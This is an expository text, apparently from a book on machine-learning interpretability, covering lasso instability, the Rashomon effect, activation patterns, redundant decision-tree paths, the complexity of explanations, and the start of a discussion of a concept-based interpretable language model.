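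Adding features can be as risky as leaving them out. If the vaccine worked entirely by raising antibody levels, and the model also included each person's antibody level, the weight on vaccination could shrink to zero. An analyst needs some knowledge of causes to decide which of these models answers a given question, and the weights don't provide it.

### Two copies of the same feature

Suppose a dataset contains the same measurement twice, so that $x_1=x_2=x$ for every patient. The lasso minimises

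$$\tfrac12\sum_i\big(y_i-(w_1+w_2)x_i\big)^2+\lambda\big(|w_1|+|w_2|\big)$$

The errors depend only on the sum of the weights. If neither weight is negative, the penalty also depends only on the sum, because $|w_1|+|w_2|=w_1+w_2$. The same holds if neither is positive. So if the best sum is 4, every way of dividing it into two non-negative weights is a solution, including giving all of it to either copy. Ridge regression, as shown earlier, divides the weight equally. The *elastic net* mixes the two penalties. Cunningham (2026), in *Regularization in Practice*, writes its penalty for each weight as

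$$\lambda\big[\alpha|w|+(1-\alpha)w^2\big]$$

where $\alpha$ sets the mixture. With $\alpha=0.5$, the penalties for four ways of reaching a sum of 4 are as follows.

| Weights on the two copies | Lasso | Ridge | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 4λ | 16λ | 10λ |
| 3 and 1 | 4λ | 10λ | 7λ |
| 2 and 2 | 4λ | 8λ | 6λ |
| 10 and −6 | 16λ | 136λ | 76λ |

The elastic net, like ridge regression, favours equal weights for the two copies, but it can still set the weights of other features to zero. Keeping both copies avoids an arbitrary choice between them but makes the formula longer and slower to work through.

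Units of measurement can arbitrarily break the lasso's tie between duplicate features. If one feature is height in metres and the other is the same height in centimetres, the centimetre version needs a weight only a hundredth as large, so the lasso always selects it. Putting both features on the same scale restores the tie.

Ryan Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, shows that the lasso has either one solution or infinitely many. All solutions for the same data and the same positive penalty give the same predictions for the training cases and have the same sum of absolute weights, and no feature has a positive weight in one and a negative weight in another. They can still contain different features, so whether a feature looks important can depend on the algorithm used. In an example with five cases and ten features, one algorithm gave the first four features weights of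 −0.893, 0.620, 0.375 and 0.497, and another gave them −0.893, 0.869, 0.624 and 0. Both gave the other six features zero weight.

The models are guaranteed to make equal predictions only on the training cases. Suppose two laboratory machines gave identical readings throughout the training period, and the first later drifts upwards by one unit. The size of the error then depends on the model's weights. A model with weights of 4 and 0 is off by 4, one with weights of 2 and 2 is off by 2, and one with weights of 0 and 4 is unaffected.

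Exact ties are uncommon for continuous measurements. Ryan Tibshirani shows that if the features follow a continuous distribution, the lasso has a unique solution with probability one. Ties arise mainly with discrete features, such as yes-or-no answers, or with processed features. But a unique solution can still be unstable. For example, if two rescaled features have a correlation of 0.95 and their covariances with the outcome are 0.50 and 0.48, the lasso keeps only the first for any $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.5. If the two covariances are swapped in a new sample, the lasso keeps only the second over the same range of $\lambda$. A change of that size is not unusual with 100 patients.

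### Unstable selection on real data

Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, tested how much the lasso's choice of features depends on the sample. They predicted the logarithm of home values from 150 features, using 51,808 owner-occupied homes from the 2011 American Housing Survey. They divided the homes at random into ten parts of about 5,000, fitted a lasso to each part, and recorded which features had non-zero weights. Every model left out more than half of the features, but a feature that one model used was often missing from another, and they found few stable patterns. Yet the models explained roughly the same share of the variation in home values.

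All ten models had the same penalty, so the differences came only from which homes were in each part. Mullainathan and Spiess attribute them to correlated features. A home's floor area and number of rooms carry much of the same information, so either can replace the other. In an ordinary regression, this overlap produces large standard errors, which show that the individual weights are uncertain. A zero in a lasso model has no such indication of uncertainty. In the main analysis, the lasso gave no weight to the number of dining rooms, but the researchers caution against inferring that dining rooms are unimportant for prices.

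A lasso fitted to all 51,808 homes would probably be steadier, but many medical datasets have far fewer than 5,000 cases. More data also does not guarantee that the lasso selects the right features. Mullainathan and Spiess cite the best-known result on when it does, which requires that only a few features matter and that the irrelevant ones are at most weakly related to them. They doubt that housing data meet these conditions.

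Breiman (2001) discusses an older case that used a selection method other than the lasso. The data covered 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, and a researcher had narrowed 19 features down to four important ones. Diaconis and Efron ran a similar selection on 500 *bootstrap samples*, each drawn at random with replacement from the original patients. None of the four features was selected in more than 60% of the samples.

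Breiman found that the selections varied partly because two features, numbers 12 and 17, were highly correlated. Either one alone provided nearly all the predictive power of a random forest, and using both was no better. Diaconis and Efron had printed the selections from ten of their samples, and seven included at least one of the two features. The selections were therefore more consistent in the information they captured than in which feature they used to capture it.

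Breiman also fitted a logistic regression to all 19 features and ranked them by the size of their weights relative to the weights' uncertainty. A model using only the top two, features 7 and 11, had an error rate of 22.9%, which is worse than the 20.6% from predicting that every patient survives. A model using only feature 12, which the ranking did not pick out, had an error rate of 15.7%, lower than the full model's 17.4%. Suppressors could produce such a ranking, but so could chance in a dataset with so few deaths. The overlap between features 12 and 17 does not explain the ranking, because removing either one made little difference.

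### Many equally accurate models

Breiman called the underlying problem the *Rashomon effect*, after a film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five features out of 30, and many of the resulting linear models often have errors within 1% of the lowest. Each suggests a different list of important features. The effect also occurs in decision trees and neural networks. When Breiman removed a random 2% or 3% of the training data, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting weights, he found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

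Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose studying all the accurate models together. They begin with a class of models $\mathcal F$, such as all linear models on the available features, and a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$. The *Rashomon set* contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most $\epsilon$ above that of the reference:

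$$\mathcal R(\epsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \mathbb E\,L(f)\le\mathbb E\,L(f_{\text{ref}})+\epsilon\}$$

They measure how much each model's accuracy depends on a feature by replacing the feature's values with those from other, randomly chosen cases. *Model reliance* is the loss after this scrambling divided by the loss before it, so 1 means no reliance and 2 means that the loss doubles. *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in the Rashomon set.

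In the previous example with two copies of a feature, let the outcome be $x$ plus noise, each with a variance of 1. A model that puts all the weight on the first copy has a reliance of 3 on it. A model that splits the weight equally has a reliance of 1.5, and one that puts all the weight on the second copy has a reliance of 1. All three models are equally accurate, so any one of them alone would give a misleading impression of how much accuracy depends on the first copy. The low end of the range shows that a model can be accurate without using the first copy.

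Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, whose formula is secret. They searched a broad, flexible class of models for those that predicted COMPAS scores fairly well, and calculated how much such models could rely on race, sex and possible proxies for them. They concluded that these were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This assumes that at least one accurate model in the class relies on these features as much as COMPAS does. The analysis doesn't rule out some dependence on race, but it is better evidence than the weights of one linear model, which ProPublica relied on.

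However, this method does not identify suppressors. In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, every accurate linear model must use $x_2$, so even the low end of its range is high. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) proves for a similar two-feature problem that scrambling gives the suppressor a non-zero importance whenever the noise in the two features is correlated. Fisher and colleagues chose the word "reliance" over "importance" to make clear that they were measuring what prediction models depend on.

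Breiman distrusted conclusions from any single simple model because many different models can predict well, and he also thought that accuracy generally required complexity. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses the first point to dispute the second. If a large and varied set of models predicts about equally well, and simple functions can closely approximate complicated ones, the set probably contains a simple model. Rudin expects this where outcomes are noisy, as with ozone levels, but not where the input determines the answer, as when a program has to recognise a chair in a photograph. In Rudin's work on predicting manhole fires in New York, complex methods did no better than logistic regression, and engineers who could read the simpler model helped to find errors in the data.

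This is a good argument for looking for a simple model before settling for a complex one. But as the number of accurate simple models grows, a reader can learn less about the world from the features and weights of any one of them.

### The covariance of each feature with the output

In 2014, Stefan Haufe and co-authors proposed a different way to summarise a linear model. Instead of reading the weights, one calculates how each feature varies with the model's output $\hat y$:

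$$a_j=\operatorname{Cov}(x_j,\hat y)$$

The list of these values is the *activation pattern*. For the suppressor example, the output is $s$, so

$$a_1=\operatorname{Cov}(s+d,\,s)=\operatorname{Var}(s),\qquad a_2=\operatorname{Cov}(d,\,s)=0$$

and the suppressor drops out. The weights describe how to extract the signal from the measurements, whereas the pattern describes how the signal shows up in the measurements. Gjølbye and colleagues explain why the formula uses the model's output and not the true outcome. Covariances with the true outcome would be the same whatever the model had learned, so they would describe the task instead of the model.

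Activation patterns also remove the arbitrary choice between duplicates, because two copies of a feature have the same covariance with the output no matter how the lasso divides the weight between them. But the pattern is no longer sparse, since a feature with a weight of zero can have a large covariance with the output. For the housing data, a pattern could have 150 entries even though each lasso model used fewer than half of the features.

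In the flu example, the model that includes age correctly gives vaccination a weight of −2. Its average predicted risk is 6% for vaccinated people and 5% for unvaccinated people, so the covariance between vaccination and the output is positive. The pattern correctly shows that vaccinated people tend to get higher predictions. A patient who took it as advice about vaccination would make the same mistake as a reader of the model without age, and in this case the weight is the better guide.

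The pattern also does not always give suppressors a value of zero once there is a penalty. With $\lambda=0.1$, the lasso's output in the earlier calculation is $0.8s+0.1d$, so the covariances are 0.9 for $x_1$ and 0.1 for the suppressor $x_2$. At $\lambda=1/3$, where the lasso drops $x_2$ altogether, they are 2/3 and 1/3. The model no longer uses $x_2$ to cancel the disturbance, so the disturbance remains in the output.

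Brain researchers use the method routinely because sensors and regions share so much noise. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* (2026) applies it to the connections between brain regions, on the grounds that weights optimised for prediction do not show each connection's true contribution. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* (2026) uses it but notes that the penalty and the correlations between sources can still affect the signs, so it compares only the sizes.

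Gjølbye and colleagues extend the idea to non-linear models. The linear formula that LIME fits near one input can also give weight to a suppressor. Their method, PatternLocal, uses training cases close to the input to convert that formula into a pattern. In tests on artificial images where the relevant pixels were known, it outperformed the other explanation methods they tried.

### What it means that the weights are correct

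Defenders of linear models can reply that all the weights in these examples are correct. The formula $x_1-x_2$ does subtract $x_2$, and a weight of −1 describes this exactly. On this view, readers are mistaken if they expect a description of the model to describe the world as well. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) makes a distinction that fits this reply. A feature can be important because it influences the model's decision, or because it is statistically related to the target. Both $x_1$ and $x_2$ are important in the first sense, but only $x_1$ is important in the second.

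Under this reply, the model remains fully simulatable. Anyone can calculate $x_1-x_2$, whether or not the features are correlated. The weights also remain useful for checking a decision. If a clerk types 40 instead of 30 for a patient's age, the weight of −0.5 is enough to show that the blood-pressure formula gives an excess that is 5 too low.

The model is only partly decomposable. Like the asthma term in the pneumonia model, the weight on $x_2$ has a clear role in the calculation, but it cannot be the strength of an association with the target, because there is no association. It is the change in the prediction when $x_2$ rises by one and the other features stay the same. This is true of any linear model, but the reader needs the full list of other features to know what the weight means. If two features are exact duplicates, the data never show one changing while the other stays the same.

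Even the question of how age affects the model's output can have two answers. If someone edits a form to make a patient ten years older, the blood-pressure formula gives a result that is 5 lower. If the patient actually grows ten years older and their excess stays the same, their blood pressure rises by 5 and the result does not change. The weight on age gives only the effect of editing the form. Haufe and colleagues cite similar cases to question what it means to say that a model "uses" a feature. The meaning is clear enough for the arithmetic, but it becomes unclear when people want to know whether a decision depends on someone's age or sex.

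Wilming, Budding and colleagues would count a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the target. This excludes suppressors, but it is too strict as a general rule if one checks each feature separately, as they propose. Neither drug would count as important in the earlier example, where patients react badly if they take exactly one of the two.

The reply is least useful to people who want to act on what a model seems to show, such as a doctor choosing a treatment. Rudin recommends interpretable models for prediction but, for learning how the data came about, advises using separate methods of causal inference and variable importance that do not depend on any single model, however simple.

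## Deep decision trees: readable steps, unreadable wholes

A full decision tree of depth 20 has $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 leaves, but any one prediction takes only 20 tests. At two seconds per test, a person reaches the answer in 40 seconds. Looking at every leaf for one second each would take twelve days nonstop. Each test may be as clear as "age over 65", so a person can read any part of the tree and work out any single output, but cannot grasp the model as a whole.

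Nobody can answer questions about such a tree's general behaviour just by reading it. A bank's regulator might ask whether the tree ever refuses an applicant it would have accepted at a younger age. In a linear model, the sign of one weight answers this. In the full tree, the bottom row alone contains half of the tests (524,288), and a test on age may favour younger applicants at one place in that row and older applicants at another.

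Real trees are rarely full, because the training procedure runs out of cases to split. Depth is the length of the longest path, so it sets only an upper limit on the number of leaves. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) grew a tree on thyroid patient data that was 48 tests deep but had only 222 nodes. Their tree for road accident data was 60 tests deep and had 9,969 nodes, whereas a full tree of that depth would have more than a billion billion leaves. A person could follow the longest path in the accident tree in two minutes, but would be unlikely to read the whole tree.

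### When the path is not the reason

*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) quotes Breiman's verdict that on interpretability "trees rate an A+". Trees are usually rated highly because the list of tests on the path to a prediction seems to explain it, although the results of some of those tests may have made no difference to the prediction.

The heart-attack tree described earlier has only three tests. It classes a patient with low blood pressure as high risk without further tests. Otherwise it checks the patient's age and, for older patients, whether the heart rhythm is abnormally fast, which also means high risk. The path to "high risk" for an older patient with a fast rhythm and adequate blood pressure therefore includes the adequate pressure, even though the tree would have given the same answer if the pressure had been low. A doctor who took the path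 as the reason might wrongly think that good blood pressure counts against the patient.

Researchers in logic-based explanation make the distinction exact. For a model $f$ and an input $x$, a set $S$ of features is a *sufficient reason* for the output if fixing those features at their current values fixes the output, whatever the others are:

$$f(z)=f(x)\quad\text{for every input } z \text{ with } z_i=x_i \text{ for all } i\in S$$

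The full set of features is always a sufficient reason, so the informative sufficient reasons are those with fewer features. A sufficient reason is *irreducible* if removing any one feature would make it insufficient. For measurements such as age, Izza and colleagues use the condition on the path ("over a certain age") instead of the exact value. For the heart patient, age and rhythm then form an irreducible reason.

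A tree can be much further from its reasons than this. Suppose an alarm should go off if a patient has at least one of $m$ warning signs:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_m)=x_1 \text{ or } x_2 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } x_m$$

Izza and colleagues prove that every tree that computes this function exactly has a path of $m$ tests on which a single feature suffices to determine the output. For a patient with none of the signs, the tree has to test all $m$ of them, because any sign it skipped might be present. A patient who has only the last sign tested on that path gets the same results until the final test. This second patient's path therefore contains $m-1$ absent signs and one present sign, which is enough on its own to set off the alarm. With 20 signs, 19 of the 20 tests on this path are unnecessary.

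Testing the signs in another order only changes which patient gets the long path. Every exact tree has this problem, so a better training procedure cannot remove it. The tree is still small, with only 21 leaves for 20 signs. The long path is not always redundant, since ruling out an alarm for a patient with no signs requires all 20 absences.

### How common redundant paths are

Researchers who design methods for small, accurate trees might hope to escape this in practice. Izza and colleagues call a path *redundant* if it includes a feature that an irreducible reason can do without, and they looked for such paths in trees that other researchers had published as examples of interpretable models. One came from OSDT, the predecessor of the GOSDT solver described earlier. It predicts from a finished game of tic-tac-toe whether the player with the crosses won, using five yes-or-no features that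 record whether that player holds the centre and each corner. It has eight leaves:

| Path | Prediction | Part of the path that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Centre yes | Win | All of it |
| Centre no, top-left yes, bottom-left yes | Win | Top-left yes, bottom-left yes |
| Centre no, top-left yes, bottom-left no, top-right yes | Win | Top-left yes, top-right yes |
| Centre no, top-left no, bottom-right yes, bottom-left yes | Win | Bottom-right yes, bottom-left yes |
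| Centre no, top-left no, bottom-right yes, bottom-left no, top-right yes | Win | Bottom-right yes, top-right yes |
| Centre no, top-left no, bottom-right no | No win | All of it |
| Centre no, top-left yes, bottom-left no, top-right no | No win | Centre no, bottom-left no, top-right no |
| Centre no, top-left no, bottom-right yes, bottom-left no, top-right no | No win | Centre no, bottom-left no, top-right no |

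Six of the eight paths are redundant, and on the fifth path, three of the five features are unnecessary. The right-hand column also makes the model much easier to understand as a whole. It shows that the tree predicts a win whenever the player holds the centre or two corners on the same side of the board, which few people would see from the paths. Every winning line in the game includes one or the other, so the tree never misses a win. It is 83% accurate, and all its errors are predicted wins that didn't happen.

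Across four tiny published trees from OSDT and GOSDT, 18 of the 29 paths were redundant, with the share in each tree ranging from 55% to 75%. One of these trees has five leaves and predicts rearrest from the COMPAS data. It predicts that a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes will be rearrested. The path to that prediction includes the clean juvenile record, but the prediction would be the same with a juvenile record. A tree from BinOCT, another method for finding optimal trees, did better on one of the same datasets, with 28% of its paths redundant. Izza and colleagues also checked 24 trees from textbooks and surveys, including the heart-attack tree, and found at least one redundant path in each.

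They then trained trees themselves on 67 public datasets. On average, 32.1% of paths were redundant in trees from Interpretable AI, a commercial tool that they limited to six levels, and 46.9% in trees from an older tool called ITI. The share varied widely between datasets. In the Interpretable AI trees, 86% of paths were redundant for a dataset of car evaluations and none were for handwritten digits.

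The number of classes probably explains part of this range. A test becomes unnecessary when both of its branches can lead to the same answer, which is more likely with two classes than with ten digits. The iris tree described earlier has three leaves for three species and no redundancy, because moving either petal measurement across its cut-off can change the answer. Izza and colleagues prove that a tree is free of redundancy only if every path is an irreducible reason, and argue that few functions allow such a tree.

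The largest reductions came from deep trees. In the thyroid tree, one path of 40 tests had irreducible reasons with only five or six features. Comparing tests with features exaggerates the redundancy, because ITI often tests the same feature several times on one path. If a path checks that a hormone level is below 9, then below 7, then above 3, a reader can merge the three tests into one range without any special theory.

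### The case for the path

*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) uses the tic-tac-toe tree to argue that "intrinsic interpretability" is a myth. Marques-Silva and his co-authors acknowledge that this argument depends on equating interpretability with short, irreducible explanations, which they conclude trees often fail to provide. Someone who takes interpretability to mean simulatability or decomposability can accept all of their results and still call a small tree interpretable, because redundancy doesn't make a test harder to read or a prediction harder to work out.

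A redundant path is still a sufficient reason, because anyone who meets all its conditions gets the same prediction. In this respect it is better than an explanation from LIME, which can be wrong about the model. The path accurately describes how the model computed the output. It misleads only when a reader assumes that every fact on it counted towards the result, as with the heart patient's blood pressure.

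A program can remove the redundancy quickly. It goes through the features on the path one at a time, lets each take any value, and checks whether a leaf with a different prediction can now be reached. If so, it keeps the feature. Otherwise, it drops the feature permanently. The work grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree times the number of features. Izza and colleagues needed an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for the Interpretable AI trees, which had taken an average of 70 seconds to train.

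The longest winning path in the tic-tac-toe tree shows what such a program has to check. Three leaves predict "no win". The path to the first in the table conflicts with the winning path only at the bottom-right corner, the second at the top-left and top-right corners, and the third only at the top-right corner. A sufficient reason has to rule out all three leaves, so it needs at least one conflicting feature from each path, and the bottom-right and top-right corners are enough.

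A person can follow a path through a decision tree without knowing the rest of the tree, but cannot tell which tests on the path mattered without checking the branches not taken. This takes a few minutes in an eight-leaf tree, but a person would need a program to do it in a tree with a million leaves. The program's output would be a post-hoc explanation, though unlike most such explanations it comes with a proof that it is correct. Izza and colleagues conclude that trees need these explanations in practice, even though inherently interpretable models are supposed to do without them.

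### Irreducible reasons and smallest reasons

The program returns a reason from which no feature can be dropped, but a shorter reason may exist. For example, two rules in the CORELS list described earlier predict arrest for men aged 18 to 20 and for anyone with more than three prior offences. If a 19-year-old man has five prior offences, his age and sex together are a sufficient reason, and neither is sufficient alone, so this reason is irreducible. His five prior offences are also a sufficient reason, with one feature instead of two.

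The program returns one or the other depending on the order in which it tries to drop features. If it starts with the prior offences, it drops them, because age and sex are enough, and then can't drop anything else. If it starts with age, it drops age, then sex, and keeps the prior offences. Both answers are correct, but a defendant told "because you are a 19-year-old man" has different grounds for complaint from one told "because you have five prior offences".

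A single path can have many irreducible reasons. In a tree for an insurance dataset, Izza and colleagues found a path of ten tests with 39 irreducible reasons, each containing two to four features. A reason can also consist entirely of features the path never tests. If the tic-tac-toe player holds all four corners but not the centre, the path tests only the centre and the two left-hand corners, though the two right-hand corners would have been enough for the same prediction.

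Finding one irreducible reason for a tree's prediction is therefore easy, but finding a smallest one can be very hard. The program would have to choose the fewest features that include at least one from every list of disagreements, and dropping features one by one can leave far more than necessary. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves that deciding whether a tree's prediction has a sufficient reason with at most $k$ features is NP-complete. As with finding the smallest tree, probably no method solves every case in *polynomial time*, where the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

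### Ranking types of model by how hard they are to question

Barceló and colleagues use results of this kind to test the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. They pick a question that someone might ask about a prediction and compare how much computation it takes to answer for different types of model. One type is "more interpretable" than another with respect to that question if answering it is in an easier complexity class for that type.

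They illustrate the questions with a journal whose software rejects a manuscript. The author might learn that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough to get it accepted, which is the *minimum change required*. The editor might instead say that the software rejects anything over ten pages in type smaller than 11 points, which is a *sufficient reason*. Or the author might learn that only one in 20 papers that cite nothing from the journal gets in. This kind of answer comes from *counting completions*, which means fixing some features, letting the rest vary, and counting how many of the resulting inputs get a "yes".

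The comparison covers models with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output. The *decision diagrams* are trees whose branches may rejoin, with no feature tested twice on a path. They include ordinary decision trees that meet the same condition. The linear models output "yes" when a weighted sum of the features reaches a threshold.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
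|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most $k$ features reverse the output? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most $k$ features? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| How many completions get a "yes"? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

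These labels indicate how hard a problem is. A coNP-complete problem is the counterpart of an NP-complete one in which a "no" answer, rather than a "yes", has a short proof. Here that proof is a single input that gets a different output. $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problems would probably stay hard even for a machine that could answer any NP question instantly. #P is the class of counting problems that correspond to NP, and researchers believe its hardest problems are harder still.

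Neural networks are never easier than trees or linear models, which agrees with the common belief. Neither trees nor linear models are easier overall. Linear models are easier for finding a smallest reason, and trees are easier for counting.

Smallest sufficient reasons are easy to find for linear models such as scorecards. Suppose a scorecard awards 5, 3, 2 and 2 points for four things an applicant may have, and accepts anyone with at least 6 points. For an applicant who has all four, we can find the smallest sufficient reason by adding items, largest first, until they guarantee acceptance even without the rest. The 5-point item alone is not enough, but adding the 3-point item guarantees 8 points, so the smallest reason has two features. This always works because an item is worth the same number of points whatever else the applicant has. In a tree, the value of fixing one feature depends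 on which others are fixed, so the features can't be ranked this way.

Counting is easy for a tree because each input ends at exactly one leaf. With yes-or-no features, a leaf after three tests receives one eighth of all possible inputs. The five winning leaves in the tic-tac-toe tree receive

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac18+\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac1{32}=\tfrac{25}{32}$$

of them, so the tree predicts a win for 25 of the 32 combinations. For a linear model, the program has to count how many combinations of weights reach the threshold, and many different combinations can have nearly the same total.

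This weakness of linear models matters less than it appears from the table. The problem is hard only when the weights are numbers with many digits. When they are small whole numbers, as on most scorecards, a program can keep the work manageable by tracking how many combinations give each possible total. On the scorecard above, eight of the 16 combinations reach 6 points. Barceló and colleagues also show that a program can approximate the count efficiently for any linear model but, under standard assumptions, not for every neural network.

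They then compared shallow neural networks with deep ones. The complexity classes in the table don't separate the two, because the questions are already hard for networks with a few layers. On a finer scale, finding the minimum change is easier with six layers than with 36 for networks whose weights have limited precision, if a conjectured hierarchy of difficulty is real.

### Forests, rule sets and rule lists

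A *random forest* combines many trees by majority vote. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that all four of these questions are as hard to answer for forests as for neural networks. They stay hard even when every tree has a small fixed size, but limiting the number of trees helps. When that number is fixed, a program can answer every question in polynomial time except the one about the smallest reason.

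Every input ends at one leaf in each tree, so a program can check every combination of leaves. Three trees with 100 leaves each have $100^3$, or a million, combinations. A hundred trees with three leaves each also have 300 leaves in total, but they have $3^{100}$ combinations, a number with 48 digits. Bassan and colleagues therefore advise practitioners who care about explanations to use a few deep trees rather than many shallow ones, although advice based on human readers tends to favour shallow trees.

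Linear models lose their advantage when two are combined. Suppose one outputs "yes" when a weighted sum is at least 1,000, the other outputs "yes" when the same sum is at most 1,000, and the pair accepts an input only if both output "yes". The pair then accepts only inputs whose sum is exactly 1,000. Deciding whether any combination of given numbers adds up to a given total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Bassan and colleagues use it to prove that checking a sufficient reason is hard even with only two linear models. Subset-sum, too, is hard only for numbers with many digits, so this difficulty would not arise with two ordinary scorecards.

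Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, find that some explanations are harder to compute for if-then rules than for trees, although the rules look at least as readable. Much of their analysis rests on a simpler problem, checking whether a model gives the same answer to every input. For a tree with no impossible paths, a program only has to check whether all the leaves have the same label. A decision set, as they define it, gives one answer if any of its rules applies and a default answer otherwise, so the program has to check whether the rules cover every possible input. The rules "A", "B but not A" and "not B" do cover everything, though this takes a moment to see. The check can be much harder with hundreds of overlapping rules, and the general problem is coNP-complete. If the model gives the same answer to every input, the empty set is a sufficient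 reason for any prediction. A program that could always find an irreducible reason quickly would therefore solve this problem quickly too.

People read a rule list from the top until a rule applies, but that rule can leave out part of the reason for the prediction, whereas a path in a tree can contain more than the reason. Marques-Silva gives a list of seven rules on six yes-or-no features that begins like this: if $x_1$ and $x_3$ hold, predict 1; otherwise, if $x_2$, $x_4$ and $x_6$ hold, predict 0; otherwise, if $x_3$ holds but $x_1$ doesn't, predict 1; otherwise, if $x_4$ and $x_6$ hold, predict 0. For an input where only $x_4$ and $x_6$ hold, the fourth rule applies and the prediction is 0. Yet $x_4$ and $x_6$ are not a sufficient reason, because an input that also has $x_1$ and $x_3$ gets a 1 from the first rule. The irreducible reason is that $x_4$ and $x_6$ hold and $x_3$ does not.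 A reader who quotes only the fourth rule therefore gives an explanation that is false for some inputs.

*Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024), a survey of the field, lists trees among the models for which finding one irreducible reason takes polynomial time, along with naive Bayes models and models whose output can only rise as their features rise. The hard cases include both decision lists and random forests, although most researchers would call only the decision lists interpretable.

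### Does computing time measure understanding?

One objection to these results is that interpretability is about people, not computers. Barceló and colleagues say that they do not offer the right definition of interpretability, that they consider only the worst case, and that the ranking depends on the questions one picks. Bassan and colleagues likewise distinguish "computational interpretability" from human understanding.

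The objection is strongest on size. A complexity class describes how the work grows across a whole type of model, so the iris tree and a tree with a million leaves get the same rating. Lipton criticized researchers who call models interpretable because of their type, and this approach also judges models by type, although its mathematics is better. A polynomial amount of work can also be far too much for a person. Finding the smallest change that reverses a tree's verdict is in the easy class, yet in Rawshan and colleagues' experiment most attempts to reverse a verdict about a wine failed, even with a small tree in view.

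A question that is hard in general can also be easy for a particular model. Anyone can find the smallest reason for the 19-year-old's prediction by looking at the three rules that predict arrest. Even for large models, the worst case may be rare. Marques-Silva draws a comparison with the simplex algorithm, a standard method for planning problems that can take exponential time but almost never does in practice. Modern solvers can find irreducible reasons for many random forests.

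The ranking can also conflict with what people find readable. A vote among hundreds of tiny trees, each using three features, is similar to the additive models with interaction terms that Caruana and colleagues called intelligible. A person could look at each tree separately and see what it contributes. But the complexity measure puts such a vote in the same group as a neural network.

A reason that a program finds quickly may still be no use to a reader because, as Marques-Silva concedes, irreducible reasons can have more features than people can cope with. One response is to accept features that determine the output with high probability rather than with certainty. In the tic-tac-toe tree, holding the top-left corner is not a sufficient reason for predicting a win, but the tree predicts a win for 14 of the 16 combinations of the other squares. A reader who accepts 87.5% needs to remember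 only one square.

That percentage treats all combinations as equally likely. The definition of a sufficient reason has a related weakness, because it covers every conceivable input, including ones that never occur. Suppose a tree for loan applications accepts all retired applicants except those under 18. No retired applicant is under 18, but because the tree contains that exception, "retired" alone is not a sufficient reason for acceptance, and the explanation must also say that the applicant is an adult.

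Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, study explanations that have to hold only for realistic inputs. Finding one requires a second model to recognise those inputs, and the difficulty of the task depends mainly on this second model. In their example, a decision tree tells images of 0 from images of 1. Finding an irreducible reason for the tree's answer takes polynomial time when the tree is considered alone, but the task becomes NP-hard if recognising realistic images takes a neural network. If a second tree can recognise them, the task still takes polynomial time, because attaching a copy of one tree to every leaf of the other gives a single larger tree. Trees with 100 and 50 leaves, for example, give one with at most 5,000. Linear models cannot be combined in this way. How models rank by difficulty of explanation therefore depends on the data as well as on the type of model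 and the question.

Computational complexity is most informative where people already depend on software to explain a model's decisions, as they would with a tree of 9,969 nodes. A program can give each person such a tree assesses a correct reason, with no unnecessary conditions, in a fraction of a second. Solvers can often do the same for a large random forest, but no known method guarantees an answer in reasonable time for every input. An organisation that has to justify each decision would therefore have reason to prefer the tree, even if nobody reads it.

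## What the label means for language models

In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters that it calls inherently interpretable. Processing one *token* (a word or part of a word) takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. At two seconds per operation, a person would need about a thousand years to process one token by hand. Nobody can simulate the whole model, so the label must be justified in some other way.

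### An additive layer of concepts

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the scores determine which token it writes. To get them, it first turns the surrounding text into a long list of numbers, the *hidden state* $h$. The score of token $y$ is the product of $h$ and a list of weights $W_y$. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how Steerling splits the hidden state into three parts just before this last step:

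$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat k$, is a sum over *known concepts*, which have names such as "Mediterranean cuisine". Each has a fixed list of numbers, $K_c$, and an activation $k_c$ between 0 and 1 that records how strongly the model detects it. The second part, $\hat u$, is a similar sum over about 100,000 *unknown concepts*, which the model forms during training and nobody has named. The *residual* $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. Because the last step is linear, the score splits in the same way:

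$$\text{score}_y=\sum_c k_c\,K_c^\top W_y+\hat u^\top W_y+\varepsilon^\top W_y$$

In an invented example, the token "goal" gets a score of 8. The concept "football" contributes 3, "sports journalism" 1.5, the unknown concepts 2.5 and the residual 1. Switching off "football" and leaving the rest unchanged lowers the score to 5.

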